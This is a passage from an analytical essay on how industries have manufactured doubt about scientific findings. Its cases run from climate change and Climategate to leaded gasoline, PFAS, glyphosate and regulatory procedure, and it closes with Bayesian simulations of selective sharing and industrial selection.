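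Seitz's charge had a small basis in fact. He wrote that nothing in the IPCC's rules permitted changes to a chapter after its acceptance. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider 1997) found that nothing in the rules forbade such changes either. Chapter authors had to respond to comments, but the rules didn't say when they had to stop. Stephen Schneider had signed Santer's letter and was hardly neutral, yet he and Paul Edwards conceded that the IPCC needed clearer rules. They also pointed out that none of the 96 governments had supported the complaint, including the oil exporters, which had good reason to support it.

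The claim that Santer had removed the doubt from the chapter was weaker, since about a fifth of the printed text dealt with uncertainties. S. Fred Singer, another physicist who disputed the warming, asked in the *Journal* whether a summary shouldn't conform to the report, rather than the other way round. He was right in principle, but the October draft had already concluded that the results "point towards a human influence on climate" before the delegates approved their summary. The printed chapter kept that conclusion. *Nature* thought the accusations generally false, but allowed that the revisions might have shifted the emphasis slightly toward the report's conclusions.

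Seitz and the coalition did not stop the policy they feared. On July 17, five weeks after the article, the American negotiator Tim Wirth cited the IPCC report at length and announced that the United States would support binding targets. But Santer spent most of his summer answering charges instead of doing research. Seitz could make his accusation in a sentence, while answering it required explaining the difference between accepting a document and approving it.

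### Physicists who opposed regulation

Seitz signed his article as chairman of the George C. Marshall Institute. He had founded it in 1984 with two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, to defend President Reagan's planned missile shield from criticism by the many scientists who thought it unworkable. All three had spent much of their careers in weapons, space or defense research. As the Cold War ended, they turned to environmental issues, and in 1989 they published a report that attributed much of the recent warming to the sun.

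Oreskes and Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* that these men saw environmental regulation as a step toward the kind of state control they had opposed in the Soviet Union. Seitz came close to confirming this when he warned in his article that IPCC reports could lead to carbon taxes and "restraints on economic growth". The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied the three founders, gave more weight to status. Physicists of their generation had advised presidents and resented losing influence to environmentalists and climate modelers.

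R.J. Reynolds had paid Seitz to advise it on medical research from the late 1970s, and Exxon later gave money to the institute. But conservative foundations, not oil companies, paid for most of the institute's early work. Payment from one industry also doesn't explain why members of the same small circle disputed the findings on acid rain and the ozone layer, which threatened different companies. It seems more likely that the companies found people who already agreed with them. Such allies are also harder to discredit, because a reporter looking for a payment behind each opinion may find none.

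The sociologist Robert Brulle tried to measure the whole movement in a 2014 paper in *Climatic Change*. He identified 91 American organizations that opposed action on climate change and found that their combined income averaged a little over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. That figure covers everything the organizations did, and the largest were general conservative think tanks that also worked on taxes, schools and defense. Nobody knows what fraction went to climate, so newspapers were wrong to report that nearly a billion dollars a year was spent on fighting climate action. Brulle could trace much of the foundation money to conservative donors, but a growing share passed through funds that conceal who gave it. His data therefore don't show whether the movement was driven mainly by conviction or whether companies had learned to hide their gifts.

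### The 1998 plan

In December 1997 governments agreed in Kyoto on a treaty to limit emissions. The following April a dozen people met to plan a campaign against it. They included staff from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern and the Marshall Institute, as well as Steve Milloy of TASSC, Philip Morris's front group. Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, circulated the draft plan.

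*Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) argued that industry had made a mistake by opposing the treaty on grounds of cost, which made it look selfish, and leaving the science to the other side. A survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" suggested that raising doubts about the science would work better. When told that some scientists doubted the human role in climate change, 58 percent said they were more likely to oppose the treaty. The plan therefore defined victory as the point when average citizens and the media "recognize" uncertainties in climate science and press coverage shows "balance".

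The planners proposed to recruit and train five scientists without a long history in the debate, to add new voices to those already heard. A Global Climate Science Data Center, with a budget of $5 million over at least two years, would serve Congress and the press as "a sound scientific alternative to the IPCC". Companies would lend the center its first staff. Another $600,000 would go to media work and $300,000 to briefings for politicians and material for schoolteachers. The planners meant to track their progress by counting the members of Congress they reached, the talk-show appearances, and the share of articles that questioned the science, whether or not the questions had merit.

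An environmental group gave the draft to the *New York Times*, which put it on the front page on April 26. The Global Climate Coalition defended the industry in *New Focus on Climate Science* (1998), saying that the document merely summarized a discussion among an informal group and that activists were trying to block open debate. The draft did lack funding, and Walker was still looking for a "plan champion". It is good evidence of what these people wanted, but it does not prove that anyone carried out the plan. Some of them may have believed their claim that "most true climate scientists" thought the science did not support the treaty. That is harder to believe of Exxon, given what its own scientists had projected.

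The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, so the plan does not explain the treaty's failure in the United States either. The senators objected to the terms and the cost, which was the argument Walker's group wanted to replace.

### The stolen emails

On November 17, 2009, an anonymous writer on a skeptical blog announced the release of more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, which compiled one of the main records of global temperature. Governments were due to meet in Copenhagen three weeks later to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, and Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator told the BBC that the emails would have a huge effect on the talks.

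In the most notorious email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote in 1999 of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He meant a decline in the density of certain tree rings, which scientists use to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers, but many readers thought he meant a decline in temperature. The density of the rings had followed measured temperatures until about 1960 and then diverged from them. For a graph in a WMO report, Jones had ended the tree-ring line early and joined thermometer readings to it.

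The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) accepted that such phrases were colloquial and not part of a systematic attempt to mislead. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010), which the university commissioned from Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, was stricter. It called the graph misleading because Jones had not explained what he had done, though it considered cutting or joining the data acceptable if the caption made this plain. Such an explanation matters because a reader who knows that the rings stopped tracking temperature in 1960 may reasonably wonder how well they tracked it in earlier centuries. The unit's scientists had discussed this problem openly in their papers, as had the IPCC in its 2007 report.

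Russell and colleagues checked the temperature record themselves. They downloaded weather-station data from the original sources, calculated the trend, and found that it held up with different selections of stations and with adjusted or raw figures. They concluded that the scientists' rigor and honesty were not in doubt and that nothing in their behavior undermined the IPCC's conclusions. But they also found a consistent failure to be open, and evidence that someone might have deleted emails so that they couldn't be obtained through future freedom of information requests. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee blamed the university for much of this. Its members had some sympathy for Jones, who believed that many of the people asking for his data only wanted to undermine his work, but they thought that publishing the data and computer code from the start would have avoided many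 of the problems.

Skeptics did not accept the verdicts. In *Climategate Inquiries*, Montford argued that the British investigations were hurried and too close to the people under investigation. He also complained that the Royal Society had let the unit suggest which papers a separate panel should read when it reviewed the unit's science. That is a fair objection to the panel, but it does not undermine the temperature record, which other people could reconstruct. The physicist Richard Muller, who had publicly criticized the "hide the decline" graph, reconstructed it with a team at Berkeley, partly funded by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2011 they reported about the same warming over land as earlier groups had found.

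The police ended their investigation of the ClimateGate email theft in July 2012 without identifying a suspect, according to BBC News' *Police end 'ClimateGate' inquiry*. They described a sophisticated attack over the internet and ruled out an insider. They had no evidence that a state or a company was behind it, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Police close the investigation into ClimateGate*. The theft is therefore not one of the oil industry's known operations, although industry-funded groups made full use of the emails. Jones and his staff received death threats. The IPCC tightened its procedures after a separate row over an error about Himalayan glaciers.

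### Governments against their own assessment

Governments can also contest an assessment, even one they requested. In 2015 they asked the IPCC for a special report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and in October 2018 their delegates approved its summary line by line. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it.

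The American delegation explained that welcoming the report would imply endorsing it. None of the four countries needed to identify an error, because the conference worked by consensus and they could block the sentence simply by objecting. The meeting ended without agreement on it. In the final text, governments welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited one another to use it. The wording did not change the science, but negotiators cite such phrases when they argue about how far to cut emissions, and all four objectors were major oil producers. The requirement that every government agree, which gives IPCC summaries their authority, also gave each of these governments a veto over how the conference responded to the report.

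### The American reversal of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the US government published an alternative climate assessment. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had run a fracking services company, chose five well-known critics of mainstream climate science to write it: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that models exaggerate the warming and that the economic damage would be smaller than commonly believed. On the day the report came out, the EPA cited it in a proposal to rescind the endangerment finding, the agency's 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The agency's limits on vehicle emissions depended on that finding.

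More than 85 climate scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, answered in early September with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the five of selecting evidence, misrepresenting the studies they cited and repeating already refuted arguments. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported the same month that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since strengthened. The five had written their report in a few months, without the open rounds of comment that an IPCC draft goes through.

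Environmental groups had meanwhile sued over how Wright set up the panel, and he dissolved it. A federal court later found that the panel had violated transparency law, according to a court filing quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026). Francis Menton, a blogger who opposes climate regulation, considers the panel's five members among the top people in their field and thinks the objection is trivial.

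The EPA rescinded the endangerment finding anyway, in February 2026. Its officials said in the final rule that they had not relied on the five authors' report. They argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives the agency no power to regulate vehicle emissions because of global climate change, and added that doing so would be futile. The scientists had won the argument over the report, but this did not save the finding, because climatologists cannot refute a claim about what a statute allows.

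States, cities and environmental groups began suing within days. The court's first scheduling order, in April, dealt only with preliminary motions, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). On July 29 many of the challengers asked the judges to pause the case for 30 days, saying that the EPA had replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule, using methods and data it had never put out for comment. Menton suspects them of trying to delay the case until a new president takes office in 2029. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on the skeptical blog Watts Up With That?, reports that six months after the first suit there was still no timetable for arguing the merits. Delay may help both sides, but the rescission stands while the case waits unless the court suspends it.

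The administration also kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in China in February 2025, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention. American scientists can still write chapters, and a group of universities took over nominating them. But if the order stands, no American delegate will help approve the next summary, and a future administration will inherit a text that the US government never agreed to.

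## What did the chemical industry add to the method?

Chemical makers had been fighting over law and procedure for decades before the EPA's 2026 decision on greenhouse gases. Far fewer people have a view on hexavalent chromium than on cigarettes, so a chemical company gains less from persuading the public than from persuading the officials who assess its product. Those officials follow written rules about which studies count and who has to prove what, and the companies learned to contest those rules.

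### Leaded gasoline

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead in gasoline stopped engines from knocking. The companies knew the pure additive was dangerous. In March 1922 Pierre du Pont, who ran General Motors and chaired DuPont, described it to his brother as "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin". In October 1924 five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline.

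Nobody yet knew whether exhaust from leaded gasoline would harm the public. At a conference called by the Surgeon General in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned of a slow poisoning that would spread before anyone noticed. Robert Kehoe was a young doctor advising the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive. He answered that nobody should discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinions", and said the company would stop selling it if someone showed an actual hazard.

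Kehoe's rule, that critics must prove harm before anyone acts, has some logic, since few products would reach the market if inventors first had to disprove every conceivable danger. (Calls for evidence-based AI policy raise the same question of who must prove what.) But the rule let sales grow while scientists looked for harm, and it didn't settle who would fund their research. In January 1926, after studying 252 men for a few months, the Surgeon General's committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It urged the government to keep investigating, but Congress did not provide the money. Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont instead funded research at Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which dominated the subject for about forty years.

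Kehoe found lead in villagers outside Mexico City who had little contact with cars, and concluded that the body naturally contained lead and could cope with it below a threshold. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes, so they were contaminated too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson pointed out that typical lead levels were not natural, and estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount.

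In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in gasoline, and Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had not proved harm. A federal appeals court ruled 5 to 4 in 1976 that a law meant to prevent harm does not require "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". Between the late 1970s and about 1990, average lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent as refiners removed lead from gasoline and canners removed it from solder.

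### PFAS and the uses of silence

If officials may not act until someone proves harm, a company that holds the only evidence can avoid regulation by withholding it. DuPont and 3M came close to this with PFAS, a family of thousands of compounds used in nonstick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. People call them "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared the published science with 39 internal documents from 1961 to 2006 that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained through lawsuits.

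In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist found that Teflon ingredients enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses. By 1970 the company's laboratory had found C8, now better known as PFOA, to be "highly toxic when inhaled". Most outside scientists considered these compounds biologically inactive until about 2000.

In 1978 DuPont's doctor reported that raised liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among its Teflon workers as among unexposed colleagues. DuPont sent the samples to two outside laboratories. Their results were correlated, but the laboratories set different limits for "normal". The company chose the more permissive limits, which reclassified most of the raised results as normal, and reported no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

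A questionnaire on workers' pregnancies followed. Of eight pregnancies at DuPont, two had produced babies with eye defects, and 3M had seen eye defects in rats. DuPont moved women away from the chemical, presenting this as a precaution. Two cases in eight are evidence, though far from proof, but DuPont told employees in 1981 that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8".

US law required companies to report substantial risks to the EPA, and in 2004 the agency accused DuPont of failing to do so. DuPont settled for $16.45 million, less than 2 percent of its yearly revenue from the chemical.

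Gaber and her colleagues looked for six tactics known from other industries and concluded that the two companies relied more on silence than on manufactured doubt. They found no sign in the archive that the companies paid for favorable research, although 3M did fund a study, published in 1996, that found no clinical liver damage in exposed men. Thirty-nine documents from one lawyer's cases can't show everything two large companies did. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* reports that other internal papers describe a strategy to "command the science".

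After the secret became public, the dispute moved to how much PFAS water may contain. New Jersey based its limit for one compound, PFOS, on damage to the immune system. The EPA shared the concern but declined to use that evidence, partly because it lacked information on human doses. Such choices can change a limit so much that a company able to influence one has little need to persuade the public. In 2016 the EPA advised a maximum of 70 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS. In 2022 it lowered its interim advice for PFOA to 0.004 parts per trillion, 17,500 times less, and in 2024 it set a binding limit of 4 parts per trillion for each compound.

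### Glyphosate

The case against glyphosate is much weaker than the case against lead or tobacco, so Monsanto's conduct is harder to judge. Monsanto introduced the chemical in 1974 as the active ingredient of Roundup, and it became the world's most widely used herbicide. In 2000 three scientists from outside the company, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, published a long review that found no risk to human health.

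Lawsuits later revealed how the review was produced. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes a May 2000 email in which a Monsanto official thanked seven employees for three years of work that included "writing" and "relationship building with the papers' authors". In 2015 the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested that the company write another paper and have outsiders "edit & sign their names", and said the company had handled the 2000 review that way.

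The journal retracted the review in November 2025. Its co-editor, Martin van den Berg, objected that the review's conclusions about cancer rested entirely on Monsanto's unpublished studies, and that nobody could tell which parts the company's employees had written. The authors may also have taken undisclosed payment from Monsanto, according to the retraction notice as quoted by Nestle (2026). Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgments had mentioned Monsanto's scientific support.

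Sixty-six scientists and consultants, including employees of Dow and of the consulting firms Exponent and Ramboll, want the retraction reversed. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the editor identified no scientific error. They add that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and that later reviewers who saw all the data agreed with the retracted paper.

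Two of those later reviews are weaker support than they look. Helmut Greim, who led the first, also signed the editorial, and one of his co-authors on the review worked for Monsanto. Monsanto paid for the second, whose expert panels included Williams. The journal that published it later issued an expression of concern because the authors had not fully disclosed the company's involvement. The regulators' assessments are better support. The EPA says it never relied on the retracted paper for its conclusions. If so, the ghostwriting may have had little effect on U.S. regulators.

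In March 2015 IARC, the agency whose study of second-hand smoke had been fought by cigarette makers, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Monsanto had expected this, and a company plan from the month before included the item "orchestrate outcry". In 2017 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main US lobby, started a campaign to change how IARC works, and Republicans in Congress questioned the agency's US funding.

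Some of the criticism was fair. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people actually encounter. It also considers only publicly available studies, so it did not consider the newest results from a large government study of American pesticide users, which were still unpublished. Those results, published in 2017, covered about 54,000 people and showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at issue in most lawsuits.

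Regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union have concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer. But in 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's finding, partly because the agency had departed from its own guidelines, as the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against pesticides, emphasizes in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). Neeley's *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (2026) reports that the EPA expects to finish a new assessment early in 2027.

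In November 2026 scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), a federal research institute, posted draft reviews of existing studies. They found a positive association between glyphosate herbicides and cancers of the blood and lymph, but wrote that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out". *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) presents this as stronger evidence of harm. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) points out that the two human studies the reviewers rated highest show no association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Both accounts are compatible with the drafts, which describe a possible risk that is small and inconsistent across studies.

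The reviews also have a political sponsor. The health department requested them in late 2025, according to NIEHS, and the department's secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against glyphosate for years. But in February 2026 President Trump told the agriculture secretary to encourage glyphosate production, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

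Courts have not settled whether Roundup causes cancer. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that people cannot sue Monsanto under state law for omitting a cancer warning that the EPA did not require. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the justices were deciding what counts as a federal labeling requirement. Their ruling makes the EPA's procedure matter even more, because a manufacturer that satisfies the agency no longer has to defend its label to juries. Juries had split in the couple of dozen Roundup cases they heard. Lieb (2026) reports in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* that a Missouri judge approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion in November, though Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer.

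### The procedural tools

Companies hire product-defense consultants to find weaknesses in studies of harm, and reanalyzing raw data is one of the consultants' main services. In 1987 the Chinese doctor Zhang Jiandong reported more stomach cancer in villages where chromium had polluted the wells. Consultants from ChemRisk, working for a California utility that faced lawsuits over chromium in water, later paid him for his data. A new paper appeared under his name in 1997 and concluded that chromium was probably not to blame. The journal retracted the paper in 2006 because it had not disclosed outside funding and intellectual input. Two years later, California state scientists reanalyzed the data and found an excess of stomach cancer.

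Reanalysis can also strengthen a finding. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that, after allowing for smoking and other factors, death rates were 26 percent higher in the city with the dirtiest air of the six American cities they studied than in the one with the cleanest. Industry groups had reason to want a check on a study that would support expensive rules, and they demanded the data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it gave the data instead to the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly. The institute's team confirmed the result in 2000, and its reanalysis was convincing because neither side controlled the team.

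Companies could also challenge a finding without reanalyzing the data. In 1996 a lawyer advised R.J. Reynolds to seek "explicit procedural hurdles" for the EPA's scientific reports. In December 2000 Congress passed the Data Quality Act, two paragraphs written by the industry lobbyist Jim Tozzi, in a huge spending bill for 2001. Philip Morris had promoted the act, which is also called the Information Quality Act. It lets people affected by information that a federal agency publishes ask the agency to correct it.

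People outside industry have used the law to correct government mistakes. In 2005 the Fish and Wildlife Service admitted errors about the habitat of the endangered Florida panther after one of its own biologists and an environmental group complained. But businesses and their allies filed 32 of the 39 early petitions with potentially large economic effects that the *Washington Post* examined. One came from Tozzi's group and corn growers, who objected to the EPA's use of studies suggesting that the weed killer atrazine disrupts hormones. They argued that the agency could not rely on such effects until it had an officially validated test for them, and no such test existed. The EPA reapproved atrazine in 2003 and agreed that hormone disruption was not yet a legitimate basis for regulating it.

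The Harvard study also led to demands to exclude research whose data the public can't see. The House of Representatives passed bills to do this in 2014, 2015 and 2017. The EPA adopted a weaker rule in January 2021, which gave such studies less weight, but a federal court struck it down within a month. Open data has a good argument behind it, since secrecy can protect errors and fraud. But people often share their medical histories only because researchers promise to keep them private, and removing names may not hide their identities. A strict rule would therefore exclude many of the best studies of pollution. If applied evenly, it would also exclude the unpublished company tests behind the 2000 glyphosate review.

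Trump's executive order of May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", asks agencies to use science that is reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to those aims, and many published findings have failed to replicate. Critics object instead to the order's enforcement. It lets political appointees "correct scientific information" and discipline offenders, according to The Guardian's *How a new AI tool could amplify doubt in pollution science* (2025). Almost every study falls short on some criterion, so an appointee who dislikes a finding can usually find a reason to set it aside.

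### Automating the search for flaws

Expert criticism is expensive, and the risk analyst Tony Cox has tried to automate some of it. Cox has done work for Philip Morris and the American Petroleum Institute, and he chaired the EPA's clean air advisory committee during Trump's first term. As chair, he proposed that the agency consider only studies showing "manipulative causation", meaning that changing the exposure would change the outcome. This is a sensible definition of a cause, but researchers can't ethically test it by assigning people to breathe dirty air for years. Chris Frey, an earlier chair of the committee, said the proposal would have needlessly excluded robust evidence of harm.

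In February 2023 Cox asked ChatGPT whether fine particle pollution causes lung cancer. The reply cited strong evidence that it does. Cox told industry researchers that after long questioning he got ChatGPT to "concede" that nobody really knows whether pollution at current outdoor levels does. He sought money for software that would do "critical thinking at scale", and the American Chemistry Council provided some. A journal soon published another of his ChatGPT conversations about pollution, in a paper partly funded by the council. One of the paper's reviewers was Steve Milloy, who had worked for Philip Morris's front group TASSC.

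Cox's tool scans scientific papers and flags passages that treat correlation as proof of causation. About 400 people had tried it by mid-2025, including researchers submitting papers to *Risk Analysis*, which Cox edits. In an email, he said the "real goal" was to review whole bodies of literature.

Critics worry that companies will use the tool to produce doubt cheaply and make it look neutral. Gretchen Goldman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told The Guardian that epidemiologists already guard against other explanations from the first day of a study, and that remaining uncertainty doesn't make their results wrong. The tool could also be biased without making any errors. If it checks only for exaggerated claims of cause, it will mostly find fault with studies that report harm. It would have flagged little in DuPont's liver tests, because DuPont claimed that nothing was wrong.

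Cox replied that he had disclosed the council's support and that the tool "has no axe to grind and no positions to push". He denied ever saying that governments should wait for certainty. To warn against trusting correlations, he cited a trial that researchers stopped in 1996 because a treatment they expected to prevent lung cancer had increased it. The example is fair, but he named no harmful policies based on such mistakes when the newspaper asked for them. He also said that the tool can check whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data, whatever those conclusions are. Independent epidemiologists could test this by giving the tool equally flawed studies, half reporting harm and half reporting none, and comparing the number of errors it misses in each half.

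## Why can a doubt campaign mislead without false data?

A company may be able to mislead officials about a small risk without faking or hiding anything. Results from studies of small risks vary by chance, so some honest studies will find no harm even if the harm is real. The company can publicize those studies and ignore the rest. The tobacco companies' 1954 booklet for doctors did some of this by promoting independent research that happened to favor cigarettes.

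It is hard to tell from history how much such tactics achieved, because addiction, filter cigarettes and ordinary lobbying also slowed regulation. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) isolated the tactic in a computer simulation. They could simulate the same research with and without a propagandist and compare what policymakers ended up believing.

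### Selective sharing

In the simulation, a group of scientists compares an old action, which everyone knows succeeds half the time, with a new one. The new action is slightly better, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.05. Each scientist starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they think the new action is to be better. In each round, scientists with a credence above 0.5 try the new action n times. The others stick with the old action and learn nothing new. All then update their credences on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. A run ends when every scientist has given up on the new action or is more than 99 percent sure it is better.

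Policymakers in the simulation do no research. They start with credences below 0.5, and each listens to a fixed number of scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policymakers only those in which the new action succeeded less than half the time.

Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence:

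new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(successes − failures)

If the new action succeeds 55 percent of the time, the fraction is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Each success in a study then multiplies the odds by 1.22, and each failure divides them by 1.22. The study's overall effect on the odds therefore depends on its score, which is its successes minus its failures.

If scientists try the new action on 100 people in a single study, there is about a 13 percent chance that it will succeed for fewer than half of them. In a study of 10 people, the chance is about 26 percent. Ten studies of 10 people also use 100 people, but the chance that the action succeeds for fewer than half the people in at least one study is 1 − 0.74^10, or about 95 percent. The propagandist can expect two or three such studies without anyone falsifying data.

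Suppose the ten studies find 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3 successes, for a total of 55 out of 100. A policymaker starts with a credence of 25 percent, the average in the simulation, and follows two scientists, one who found 6 successes and one who found 5. The propagandist sends her the three studies with 4, 4 and 3 successes.

| What the policymaker reads | Total score | Her credence afterward |
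|---|---|---|
| The two scientists she follows | +2 | 33% |
| Those two, plus the propagandist's three | −6 | 9% |
| All ten studies | +10 | 71% |
| All ten, plus the propagandist's three again | +2 | 33% |

In the last row, she counts three studies twice. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the results were otherwise similar.

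The same arithmetic shows whether the policymaker moves toward the truth in the long run. If ten scientists each run a study of 10 people every round, the results the propagandist selects score about −8 per round on average, while each scientist the policymaker follows adds 1. She therefore has to follow at least eight of the ten to move toward the truth. With studies of 100 people, the propagandist's selection still scores about −8, because misleading results are rarer but more convincing. Each scientist she follows now adds 10, so following one is enough.

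Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation with 4 to 50 scientists, studies of 1 to 1,000 trials, and success rates for the new action from 51 to 70 percent. In many cases, all the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Adding scientists often made this worse, because policymakers still listened to the same number of scientists while the propagandist had more studies to choose from. When the misleading studies outweighed the others, a long scientific debate also helped the propagandist.

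The propagandist can also pay for new studies and publish only the unfavorable ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 trials could run them as 1,000 studies of one person each and publish the roughly 450 failures. A single study of 1,000 people would have less than one chance in a thousand of giving the wrong result. But sharing other people's studies is often more effective than paying for new ones. It costs little, and nobody can dismiss the results as company research.

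This depends on policymakers taking each result at face value. If the policymaker in the example knew that the propagandist had searched ten studies and sent her every unfavorable one, she could infer that the other seven were not. By Bayes' rule, the same three studies should then raise her credence from 25 to about 52 percent. Real officials often suspect that a company is being selective, which is one reason companies use front groups. But few officials know how many studies a company looked through.

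Weatherall and colleagues argue that their results, together with the historical record, give strong reasons to think such tactics were an important cause of the long delay in regulating tobacco. Their argument is more convincing for second-hand smoke than for smoking itself. Second-hand smoke adds only a small risk of lung cancer, so the companies had plenty of honest but inconclusive studies to publicize, including IARC's. The risk to heavy smokers is so large that hardly any competent study would miss it by chance. To cast doubt on that risk, the companies relied more on speculation about heredity and calls for further research, both of which the simulation leaves out.

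### Industrial selection

A sponsor can also change which results scientists produce without changing any scientist's mind. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). A company looks for researchers whose methods already favor its product and funds them. With this money, the researchers publish more, train more students and gain influence, so their methods spread.

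Their main example is a group of heart drugs. Doctors believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, and hoped to prevent attacks by suppressing the irregular beats. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could themselves be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became more regular, which they could measure in days or weeks instead of the years needed to measure survival.

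Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker test, and they arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies, the companies canceled his contracts. The quicker test gradually became the default, even among researchers without industry money.

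A large trial finally counted deaths. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking two of the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Estimates of the deaths from wide use of these drugs start in the tens of thousands. Yet Morganroth had favored the quicker test before he worked with industry, and researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

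Holman and Bruner then simulated a field of 20 researchers comparing a harmful drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50 percent of the time without the drug and 45 percent with it. Each researcher's method has its own bias, so some methods make the drug look better than it is. Now and then a newcomer replaces a researcher and copies the method of someone already in the field. Each researcher's chance of being copied equals their share of all the trials.

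In the simulation, the company gives extra trials to researchers whose methods favor the drug by more than a set margin. A researcher who normally runs 75 trials a round and receives 100 more becomes 2.3 times as likely to train the next newcomer as an unfunded colleague who runs 75. Even modest funding makes the field less likely to reach the right answer, although the simulated researchers are honest and the money does not affect their judgment. If all the researchers use the same method, the company cannot select among them by method, and its money does not have this effect.

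Public funding sometimes made the problem worse. In one version, a public agency supported every researcher who ran more than 75 trials. A researcher with 70 trials of her own and 20 funded by the company qualified, while a colleague with 70 trials and no company money did not. Public funding helped only when the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to support. This rule would be unpopular because it requires a grant committee to disregard good work based on who paid for it.

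Industrial selection could explain at least part of the difference Barnes and Bero found between reviews of second-hand smoke by authors with and without industry ties. But the heart drugs are only one case, and nobody knows what would have happened without the companies. The quicker test was also far cheaper, so it might have spread anyway.

A sponsor can also mislead by choosing which research topics to support. Weatherall and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's support for Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His research was sound, but it helped the companies argue that something other than cigarettes was to blame.

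### Seepage

The scientists in these simulations report whatever they find, but real scientists under attack may hold back. In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued that critics of climate science had affected how climate scientists described their own findings. They define seepage as scientists adopting assumptions or language from outside critics and departing from their usual standards without a good scientific reason.

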